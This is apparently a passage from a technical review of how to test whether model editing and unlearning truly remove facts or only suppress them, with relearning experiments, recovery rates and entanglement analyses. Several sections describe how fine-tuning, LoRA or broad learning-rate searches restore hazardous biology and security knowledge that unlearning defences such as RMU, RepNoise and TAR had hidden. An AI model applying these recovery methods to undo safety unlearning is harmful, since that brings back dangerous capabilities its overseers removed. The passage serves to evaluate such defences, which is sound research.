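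This is probably true of that model, but the step counts don't establish it. Rupa and Andy give no count for a model that never held the secret, and a network this small might learn a short string in a step or two. They also record two steps for the unedited model, which already gave the secret with a probability of 1.000, so a difference of one step means very little. The probe's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. For a related set of runs, they acknowledge that when a model holds only one secret, the probe has a single memorised example, so a perfect score is almost automatic.

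A lower learning rate would have spread the relearning over more steps and made differences visible. A tester should try several learning rates and repeat each run with different random seeds, because the number of steps can vary between runs.

### Facts that a model can work out again

The cake temperature is harder to test this way because general baking knowledge already makes 350°F a likely answer, so even a model that never read the figure would learn it quickly. Suppose the edited model takes 4 steps to learn 350°F and 20 to learn 425°F, a saving of 80 percent, and the reference model takes 8 and 20, a saving of 60 percent. Most of the edited model's saving would then come from general baking knowledge.

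Training text can also reteach the original answer without stating it, by supplying related facts. An edited model fine-tuned on recipes for muffins, biscuits and brownies may return to 350°F for cakes by analogy. Similarly, a model could work out that the WHO was founded in 1948 from text saying that it turned fifty in 1998. In both cases the answer comes from the new text, so a model with no trace of the original could give it too.

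To keep such hints out of one of their test datasets, Deeb and Roger filtered more than 3,000 questions on biological and computer security down to 785. They removed questions that rely on a shared skill and pairs of questions that looked too similar, and they accept that most of the removed questions were probably harmless to the test.

### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger avoid the baseline problem by testing the model only on facts they don't retrain it on. They apply an unlearning method to a set of facts, retrain the model on the correct answers to 628 of them, and test it on the remaining 157. The facts are independent, so the model can't learn the 157 answers from the 628. If it starts to answer the 157 correctly, those answers must still have been in the weights. Retraining seems to work by reversing a general tendency to withhold or scramble the facts, which affected both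 groups.

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining. The set closest to the WHO example contains twentieth-century events and their years, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. The other two contain general exam questions and the filtered security questions. They tested three unlearning methods:

- *Gradient difference* runs training in reverse on the facts to forget, making the correct answers less probable, while training normally on other text.
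- *RMU* scrambles the activations in some layers when the model reads text about the facts to forget, and keeps the activations on other text as they were.
- *Random incorrect answers* trains the model on statements that give wrong answers, such as 1978, 1971 and 1973 for the King of Spain.

The last method is the closest to overwriting. All three methods used plain sentences for unlearning, but four-option multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. The original answer therefore appears in the test prompt, but so do three alternatives, so copying from the prompt can't explain why the model picks it.

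Deeb and Roger calculate a *recovery rate* by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent for every method when the model had lost no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on other material. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one test, they strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the other material fell to 25 percent, the level of guessing, and retraining still brought back most of the years.

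The ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 80 percent and the unlearned model scores 70.4 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent. A model that had lost everything would still score 25 percent by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31 percent. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model recovers 45.4 of 55 points, or about 83 percent.

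In this experiment, training on incorrect answers reduced accuracy less than the other methods did, so there was less to recover. It also taught the model several wrong answers for each fact, while an editor normally teaches one consistently. The experiment shows that a model can keep an original answer through training on contradictory statements, but not how well a single, well-supported new answer displaces it.

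Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, recorded the accuracy after each of six passes through the training facts, and reported the best result on the test facts. Picking the best of these 36 scores also makes the reported accuracy somewhat too high. This selection effect is probably small, since their control model, which had never learned the invented birthdays, scored only about six points above guessing under the same procedure.

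To adapt the method, a tester could overwrite the founding years of 250 organisations, retrain the model on the original years of 200 of them, and ask about the other 50. Years need some care, because the model might guess an organisation's date from those of others founded in the same wave. The tester should count how often the original year returns compared with an equally plausible year that was neither the original nor the new answer. If 1948 returns for the WHO and 1947 doesn't, and this pattern holds across the 50, the edits suppressed the originals.

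A failure to recover the original facts is less informative. Deeb and Roger expect their method to miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network, because uncovering one would not uncover the others. Using ROME to edit each founding year separately, in a direction specific to its subject, might hide the years in this way.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger also ran the test on random birthdays, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35 percent for the other two methods. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a 35 percent recovery rate would mean accuracy only ten points above guessing. So these two methods, which only hid facts learned in pretraining, seem to have removed most of the facts learned in fine-tuning.

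This result changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining after unlearning recovered the birthdays. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. It's surprising that a few duplicates could matter this much, so the exact figures may depend heavily on details of the data.

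They also checked that retraining can recover fine-tuned facts that are known to still be in the model. They taught the model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, until it reached 98 percent accuracy. They then ran unlearning on the second half only, so the layers that had learned the birthdays could not change. After unlearning, accuracy was 35 percent on the birthdays the model had to forget and 82 percent on other invented birthdays. Retraining raised the 35 percent to 83 percent. The method can therefore recover facts that were hidden quite selectively, at least in this artificial way.

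Rupa and Andy found a related difference in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They fine-tuned it until it had memorised an invented string, then applied a probe that could recognise texts the model had memorised in pretraining. The probe classified the string no better than chance. The difference may not hold in larger models.

The comparison also suggests that an overwritten fact's original answer, learned in pretraining, may be harder to remove than the new answer, learned in fine-tuning. If so, almost any further training would tend to favour the original. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and a fact taught through 40,000 varied documents might behave more like a pretrained one.

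### Recovery from ordinary text

Sometimes a model recovers forgotten facts after training on unrelated text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried to remove biology knowledge from two chat models, Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. One method was RMU and the other was LLMU, which mainly trains in reverse on the biology text. They then fine-tuned the models for 1,000 steps on general web pages. The table shows the percentage of biology questions that each model answered correctly. The third column counts only the questions the model answered.

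| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unlearning, when it answered | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6 | 7.4 | 47.2 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6 | 9.7 | 38.6 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 69.6 | 11.7 | 57.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 34.2 | 69.5 |

In most cases, 100 steps were enough for a full recovery. Doshi and Stickland take this as evidence that unlearning had taught the models a filter that stops them from answering. The third column supports this. The unlearned models scored far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, but only because they often gave no usable answer. When they did answer, they were right much more often than chance.

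Training on general text for 100 steps is very unlikely to teach a model most of the biology it would need for exam questions, although web pages contain some biology and Doshi and Stickland had no reference model that had never learned any. Some of the recovery was probably a repair of general language ability, since LLMU had left Llama 3 much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Rupa and Andy got the opposite result with their tiny model. They fine-tuned the edited model for 50 steps on background text that never mentioned the secret, and the secret's probability stayed below 0.3 percent. In a control network that had never been trained, the same text raised it no higher than 1.6 percent. Direct training on the secret, however, brought it back at once.

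The two results are consistent if unlearning a whole subject mainly teaches the model a general tendency not to answer, which fine-tuning on ordinary text reverses, while a narrow edit changes a single string that such fine-tuning wouldn't affect. A single overwritten fact, such as the WHO's founding year, seems closer to the second case, so failing to bring back 1948 by fine-tuning on unrelated text is only weak evidence of replacement.

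### Why the form of the sentences matters

Harmless training data sometimes brings back forgotten material, and an earlier benchmark called BLUR seemed to show that this happens because the data covers a related topic. For example, after an unlearning method made a model forget facts about Harry Potter, fine-tuning on descriptions of the character restored more of them than fine-tuning on general text about wizards, and meaningless filler text restored the least.

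*Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces much of this ordering to unequal amounts of training. The BLUR datasets differed in size, and the benchmark measured recovery after one pass through each, so a model trained on a larger dataset received more updates. When the researchers trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the best recovery at any step, related topics lost most of their advantage. For Harry Potter, even the filler text did about as well as the descriptions.

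They then compared fine-tuning on the same topic as the test questions with fine-tuning on the same sentence form. They took a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, and applied unlearning methods targeting ten of them. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other contained questions that asked for full names in the same form, but about authors who had not been targeted for unlearning.

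Under all three unlearning methods, fine-tuning on questions of the same form brought back more names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. With one method, after 50 unlearning steps, training on questions about the same authors recovered nothing even after many steps, while training on same-form questions restored names after a few. The result is more striking because the questions about the same authors contained some of the missing names, such as one asking where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. However, learning that an author comes from a city doesn't necessarily teach a model to name the author when given the city.

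To explain this, the researchers divided each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning had lowered the probability of the template much more than that of the name. Training on other authors restored the template, and the name came back with it. When they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the method had to suppress the names themselves. After 50 unlearning steps on the reworded questions, no names returned during fine-tuning.

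A tester looking for 1948 should therefore include training text in the form the editor used, such as founding years of other organisations, as well as text about public health. An edit trained on one sentence would probably be the most vulnerable to such text. SDF uses thousands of varied documents, which may protect its edits in the same way as rewording, but the experiment tested removing facts without replacing them with new answers.

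### Recall that collapses and returns

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern than the one usually assumed in relearning tests, where a fact is either available or not and training changes this gradually. They trained a transformer on invented biographies of 4,000 people, split into two equal groups. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, the first group's answers came from one half of a list and the second group's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers came only from the second half.

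Recall of the first group's facts collapsed almost immediately, before the model had learned the new ones. It then partly recovered, although the model never saw the first group's facts again, and later declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from the whole list, recall declined slowly without collapsing or recovering.

A small mathematical model reproduces the pattern. It represents each fact *i* by a key

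kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ

where μ is shared by all facts, eᵢ belongs to one fact, and α sets how much they share. Because every key contains μ, training on new facts moves the hidden states of old ones too, approximately at the rate

dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. This moves every old fact in the same direction, towards the half of the list that holds the new answers, so the old answers lose out.

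The recovery comes from normalisation, the step in which the network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. If the shared shift has length 4 and a fact's individual part has length 3, the whole state has length 5 and the individual part makes up 0.6 of it. If the shift grows to 40, the individual part shrinks to about 0.07 and has almost no effect. Palit and colleagues show that the length of the shift, s, changes as

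ds/dt = c (σ γ_shared − s γ_individual)

where c is positive and σ is the size of the individual parts of the new facts. The two γ terms measure how far the shared and individual parts favour the correct new answers. At first the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so γ_individual is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned something about each person, γ_individual becomes positive, the shift shrinks, and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, which causes the slow decline.

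In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the old facts' answer scores completely removed the collapse. The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text, and tracked 422 facts it already knew. When the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered on its own. The researchers suggest this happens because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the strongest component of each weight update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

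These experiments show that a single measurement can mislead, but not what happens to an overwritten fact, because nobody had contradicted the old facts. A tester might find after 200 steps that the model gives neither 1948 nor 1949, then find later that one of them has returned. Asking about the fact repeatedly throughout training is safer. A large batch of edits with similar new answers might also hide the original answers through a common shift, although Palit and colleagues didn't test this. Their repair isn't a fair test of suppression if the update it changes is the edit itself, because calculating the repair requires the weights from before the edit.

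### Whether the new answer survives

The same kind of training can instead test whether the new answer lasts. Developers often fine-tune models for other purposes after an edit, and a replacement should survive this about as well as a pretrained fact does. Wen and Zhang (2025) tested this, mainly on GPT-2 XL, in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They edited 50 facts, for example changing the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple, and continued each edit until the model gave the new answer. They used ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which trains a separate network to calculate the edits. They also tracked 100 unedited pretrained facts for comparison.

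They then removed examples related to the edits from the training data and fine-tuned the edited models on general web text, other factual statements, classifying film reviews, or following instructions. Recall of the pretrained facts was about 80 percent after every kind of training, whichever editing method was used. Recall of the edited facts was generally lower. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT kept the fewest edits on three of the four tasks, but models edited with ROME kept the most when the training text consisted of factual statements in the same style as the edits. Edits made with MALMEN were recalled as well as the pretrained facts on three tasks, but less well after training on the factual statements.

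The comparison isn't quite fair to the edits because Wen and Zhang chose pretrained facts to which the model gave by far the highest probability, whereas an edit that had only just succeeded could fail after a small change. The tester can correct for this by choosing pretrained facts that start with about the same probability as the new answers.

Survival also depends on which layers the training changes. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and when Wen and Zhang trained only those after the fortieth, the edited facts survived as well as the pretrained ones. In another test, they made the edits at layer 10 and trained five layers at a time. The edited facts survived worst when the trained layers were centred on layer 10, while the pretrained facts survived about equally well whichever layers were trained. This fits the idea that an edit is stored in one place while a pretrained fact is spread out. It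 also means that fine-tuning only late layers will make a fragile edit look durable.

Wen and Zhang counted an edit as lost when the new answer was no longer the model's first choice. The answer that replaces it matters at least as much, because a third answer isn't a sign of suppression. Suppose a tester overwrites 100 founding years, fine-tunes the model on unrelated text, and finds that 70 of the new answers survive, compared with 85 of 100 matched pretrained facts. If the original year returns for 24 of the 30 lost answers and a neighbouring year chosen for comparison appears for 2, most of those 30 originals had only been suppressed. If each year appears about 3 times, the new answers are fragile but there is little sign that the old ones remain.

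A model can also keep the new answer through any amount of unrelated training while still holding the original, because that training may not affect either one. Keeping 1949 through such training is therefore evidence that the model has integrated it, but doesn't show whether 1948 has lost its advantage.

### When training itself is harder

A developer can make a model resist further training without removing anything. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning on that material works badly. Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model on some of the affected facts, trying many more learning rates and lengths of training than in their other experiments. With the best settings, the RepNoise model did as well on the remaining facts as the original model did after retraining. A tester who had tried only one learning rate might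 have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The training method also affects how easily the original answer returns. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, training with LoRA restored forgotten names faster than training all the weights. Deeb and Roger note that another defence, TAR, also fails against methods like LoRA. A tester should compare LoRA and full training on other facts, then report the result for the tested fact using the method that recovered the original answers more easily.

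Comparing 1948 with 1947 also helps here. If a defence slows all learning, both years will take longer and the saving will stay near zero, so the tester should also check how quickly the model learns an unrelated new fact. If the defence targets the original answer, 1948 might take 300 steps and 1947 only 30. The saving would then be strongly negative, and anyone who compared several years could still identify 1948 as the original answer.

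## Deciding whether complete replacement is a coherent target

All five kinds of test rest on the assumption that some model could pass them, but there are several reasons to think none could. A network might store a fact in so many places, and so mixed up with other facts, that nobody could remove it cleanly. The new answer might not determine what else should change. The model might have had no single settled answer to replace. If any of these is true, traces of 1948 are weak evidence of a bad edit, because every edit would leave some.

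### Facts stored in more than one place

Locate-and-edit methods are based on the assumption that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J could already complete. They used the tracing method of Meng and colleagues to measure how much of each fact the activations at each layer carried, then edited the facts with ROME at nine layers and compared the results.

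On average, ROME achieved over 96 percent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, where editors normally apply ROME in this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing was also nearly useless for choosing where to erase a fact.

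Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store any given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. If so, an edit can succeed by suppressing the original fact while leaving most of it in place. The evidence is indirect, because tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, not which weights store it.

A network can also compensate for a missing part while it runs, with no change to its weights. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took a language model with 7 billion weights and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then used the logit lens to measure how much each layer contributed to the model's top answer. In their examples, which they describe as largely anecdotal, a later attention layer contributed more than before and made up for part of the loss.

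An editor who removes 1948 from one component might therefore find that another supplies it. The same effect could mislead a tester who disables the component that supplies 1949, because others might then supply it and keep 1948 hidden. Both findings help explain why small edits tend to suppress facts, but they don't show that removal is impossible, because developers can change every weight in a network or train a new one without the fact.

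### What the neighbouring facts still imply

Removing every direct record that the WHO was founded in 1948 wouldn't erase the fact, because anyone could still work it out from the organization's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. The editor could move the anniversary to 1999, but would then have to change the date of the first World Health Assembly, and then whatever the model stores about other events of 1948. Each step makes the model wrong about something the editor didn't intend to change.

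Erasing a well-connected fact conflicts with locality, the requirement to leave other facts alone, because those other facts can imply the erased one. The no-advantage claim avoids this conflict if the tester chooses the reference model carefully. Suppose an edit overwrites 1948 as the WHO's founding year, and the reference model never read a founding year but did read about the fiftieth anniversary in 1998. If the reference model gives 1948 a probability of 20 percent and 1947 a probability of 1 percent, and the edited model gives them 4 and 0.2 percent, then 1948 is 20 times as probable as 1947 in both models. The original answer therefore has no advantage in the edited model beyond what the anniversary implies.

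A reference model whose training data also left out the anniversary might rate the two years equally likely. Compared with that model, the same edited model would show an advantage of ln 20, or about 3 nats. Each reference fits a different idea of what the editor set out to remove, so the tester has to decide before running any test whether "the fact" includes the anniversary.

### Many worlds fit one new answer

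Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that a new fact often doesn't determine what else should be true. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but in many cases nobody can say which world that is.

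The date of the WHO's first assembly raised the same problem, which gets worse the stranger the new answer is. It is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought cheese home if the moon were made of it. People who edit models would most like to test their methods on such extreme changes, but the correct consequences of these changes are the hardest to list.

Editing datasets add to the difficulty because they give only a prompt and an answer, with no source. A person told that the WHO was founded in 1949 would want to know the source before deciding which other beliefs to revise.

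To get around these problems, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right consequences. They generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text, and fitted a simple statistical model to the same text as a standard of rational revision. If a text gives answer *o* for a subject c(o) times, out of K possible answers and C statements in total, the statistical model assigns it the probability

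p(o) = (1 + c(o)) / (K + C)

An edit counts as a batch of extra statements, 1,000 of them in one version. The model then works out the consequences by averaging over the possible causes:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

After the researchers edited the transformer with a rank-one LoRA update, it always gave the new answer to the edited question. But when the edit should also have changed the person's most likely occupation, the transformer gave the right occupation only 1 percent of the time. The experiment tested one editing method on a small network that hadn't learned what words like "not" mean, so it doesn't set a limit on what editing can do. It does show that the right consequences of an edit can be determined exactly once someone has specified how the facts depend on each other. The universe contexts in SDF specify these dependencies informally.

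Under this formula, two things an editor might want also conflict: that the model update as a rational reader would, and that it treat the old answer like any other wrong answer. Suppose there are ten possible founding years, and a language model has read 1948 forty times and no other year. After an edit equivalent to 1,000 statements of 1949, the statistical model gives 1949 a probability of 95.3 percent, 1948 a probability of 3.9 percent, and 1947 less than 0.1 percent. By this standard, a rational reader would adopt 1949 but still consider 1948 about 41 times as probable as 1947.

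That favors the original answer, so even a perfectly rational revision would count as suppression here. The editor has to choose between a model that balances the new evidence against the old and one that behaves as if it had never been trained on the old evidence, and only the second has replaced 1948.

### Whether there is one answer to replace

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a system as having a belief to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour. This works well for animals because people have a good idea of what animals want and can infer their beliefs from their actions. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A chatbot's only actions are its statements, so if two of them conflict, no other behaviour can show which one reflects its belief.

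The researchers also found that some prompts change a model's answers much more firmly than others. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. But when a prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or a benchmark prompt put the model in a dramatic role, such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach, telling the model to stop roleplaying almost always worked. The researchers conclude that some prompts actually change what a model believes, which would mean that the belief is a property of the model and the context together.

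Hase and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model trained on text by many authors simulates those authors without having beliefs of its own. It would then be unclear whose belief an edit had changed. For example, an edited model that continues a 1998 newspaper article about the WHO's anniversary should put the founding in 1948, as such an article would. The same model might answer 1949 when a user asks it directly. By the definitions used here, the edit has not replaced 1948, even though the model is doing what its original training rewarded.

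A model's representation of ordinary facts also varies with context, which weakens this objection. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse how a probe classified ordinary facts by announcing an "opposite day". Smith and colleagues expect the effect of context to depend mostly on a belief's content rather than on how the model acquired it. They also point out that checking whether SDF has implanted a belief is essentially the same problem as checking whether any model holds one.

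The fairer standard is therefore *parity*, meaning that 1949 should hold up about as well as an unedited fact, such as UNICEF's founding in 1946, rather than hold in every context. Suppose that across the same 100 contexts, the model gives 1946 for UNICEF in 88 and 1949 for the WHO in 85. That is close to parity. But if 13 of the 15 failures for the WHO give 1948, while the failures for UNICEF scatter over several years, the model still favours 1948 over other false answers. Parity is a good standard for integration, but testers still need to compare 1948 with other false answers.

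### Replacement as a matter of degree

None of these comparisons requires knowing where the model stores the fact. For any test *t*, the original answer's advantage, A(t), is how much more often *t* produces 1948 than 1947 in the edited model, minus the same difference in the reference model.

The tester then states a *budget*, the set of tests that the claim covers. It might include 2,000 prompts that don't mention 1948, steering at five layers, and up to 300 steps of training on other facts. If A(t) stays within a chosen margin of zero for every test in the budget, the model has replaced the original answer relative to that budget. If not, the largest value of A(t) measures how far the model is from replacing it. A low value may be harder to achieve when the model stores the fact in several places, but its meaning is the same.

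Under this definition, adding a test to the budget can raise the largest advantage but never lower it, so a better test can overturn a finding of replacement but not a well-established finding of suppression. The same fact could count as replaced this year and suppressed next year without any change to the model's weights, much as a lock counts as secure until someone learns to pick it. That is awkward for a property of a model, but the problem goes away if the budget is always stated with the claim.

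The definition also has to be one that some possible model could meet. Hase and colleagues argue that if models can hold coherent beliefs at all, some setting of the weights should make a model hold the new belief coherently. They think a few training steps on one question and answer may not reach that setting. A developer could in principle reach such a setting by pretraining a model on text that gives 1949 throughout, but would first have to decide what to write about the anniversary.

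### A network whose weights a person can read

No one can read a fact off the weights of a large language model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks small enough to inspect. Each network learned a logical formula with 16 to 64 true-or-false inputs, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true, or inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all true". Each group of inputs, called a *clause*, stands for one piece of knowledge. After training, the first layer's weights show which inputs belong to which clause.

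The researchers used three methods to remove one or two clauses from each network while keeping the others. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the clause. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the old one on data that leaves out the clause. The researchers then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 steps and recorded when it recognised the clause at least 80 percent of the time.

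| Method | Change in the clause's weights (0 = same direction, 1 = unrelated) | Median steps to return, training on the clause | Runs in which it returned after training only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 | 0% |

The first two methods clearly suppressed the clause. They left its weights almost unchanged, and training on other clauses often brought it back. When clauses shared some of their inputs, it came back more often, in 83 percent of runs after gradient ascent and in all runs after the task vector method. Entanglement with retained knowledge therefore made the old knowledge easier to recover.

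The researchers also compared the direction of each method's weight change with the direction of the later fine-tuning. After the task vector method, nearly all of the fine-tuning change lay along the same line, with a ratio close to 1, whereas a random change to clauses of four to eight inputs would average about 0.3 to 0.4. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning reverses the removal. The ratio doesn't show which way the weights moved along the line, but the return of the clause makes a reversal the likely explanation.

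Distillation comes close to providing a reference model, since the new network never had the old weights. The distilled network needed 17 steps to learn the clause, compared with 7 after gradient ascent. Part of this difference may be because the distilled network was worse at learning anything new. When trained on all the clauses, including the missing one, it did not reach 80 percent on the missing clause within 60 steps.

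So a network can lose a piece of knowledge and keep the rest, at least when someone rebuilds it from random weights. The result doesn't extend to overwriting, because the researchers removed clauses without teaching new ones in their place. The clauses also don't imply one another, so the experiment had no equivalent of the 1998 anniversary.

### Two features on one line

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied what happens when two pieces of knowledge share the same part of a network. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs all 16, so the features have to overlap. In one set of 100 networks, they made features A and B point in exactly opposite directions, so the compressed state recorded only the difference between them.

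This setting gives the entanglement objection an exact form. If the cosine of the angle between two features is ρ, any linear edit that removes B and leaves A unchanged must amplify some other direction by at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

This is a factor of 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. Clean removal therefore takes a larger edit as the overlap grows, and it is impossible only when the directions are identical or opposite. This limit applies to linear edits of the compressed state. A network can still hide B at the output, where a nonlinear function turns low scores into zero.

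The researchers hid B in this way by training its output towards zero while keeping the compression fixed. They measured how often each network gave a higher output to an input containing B than to an input without it, where 50 percent is guessing. After the suppression, this rate fell to 50.5 percent. They then restored one number, the constant added to B's score just before the output, to its value from before the suppression, and the rate rose to 81.5 percent. The constant shifts every input's score by the same amount, so it can't contain information about which inputs include B. That information must have survived in the other weights.

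Another intervention, which ignored the sign of the hidden score, also made B's output much larger, but the output then responded more strongly to A than to B, and the score fell to 15.9 percent. A tester who checked only whether the output had increased would have counted this as recovery, like a tester who sees 1948 return and doesn't check 1947.

The results changed when the researchers let the compression weights train too. B's contribution to the compressed state shrank by about 99 percent, and restoring the constant no longer helped. Training only the other 15 outputs had nearly the same effect, because B was interfering with their reconstruction. A linear probe could then barely detect B, but a more flexible classifier still scored 72 percent, compared with 93 percent before the suppression. Adding a little noise reduced this to about 50 percent. How much of B remained therefore depended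 on the test.

The finding that ordinary training on other knowledge can wear away an unwanted feature depends on that feature, B, being statistically independent of the others, so that it only interferes with them. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that if the features are correlated, training could favor keeping part of B's contribution. The WHO's founding year is strongly correlated with the dates of its anniversaries, so continued training on those dates might help preserve 1948. The researchers don't claim that language models behave like their network.

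### Which claims survive

| Claim | Main difficulty | Form that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | Answers vary with context | The model gives the new answer at a stated rate over stated contexts |
| Integration | The new answer doesn't settle its own consequences | Parity with matched pretrained facts, on consequences that the editor has specified |
| No advantage | Neighbouring facts may imply the original answer | No more than a stated advantage over a chosen reference model, within a stated budget of tests |
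| Erasure | Neighbouring facts contain the information, and no finite set of tests can confirm that it is gone | An exact standard for isolated facts that nobody could infer |

The claim that a model's answer has changed needs only a small adjustment. The claim that the model has integrated the new fact needs more work, because the editor has to describe a world in which the fact is true before anyone can test whether the model fits it. This is easier for an edit about the WHO, where a few dates have to move, than for one about baking a cake at 450°F, where the description has to explain why the cake doesn't burn.

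The no-advantage claim matters most for telling replacement from suppression, and the objections about storage do not affect it. It withstands the objection about neighbouring facts only if the tester specifies which of those facts the reference model may have read. For the WHO, the tester has to decide about a few anniversaries. Reasonable testers could disagree about the cake, because they would have to decide how much baking the reference model may have learned.

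Erasure is a coherent aim for something like an invented birthday, which follows from nothing else the model has learned, so retraining without it would erase it. Erasing the cake temperature would require removing much of what the model has learned about baking, which no editor who wanted to change one number would accept. The WHO's founding year falls between the two, since erasing it would mean changing every date that depends on it. An editor who wants to change only the founding year can aim for replacement but not erasure.
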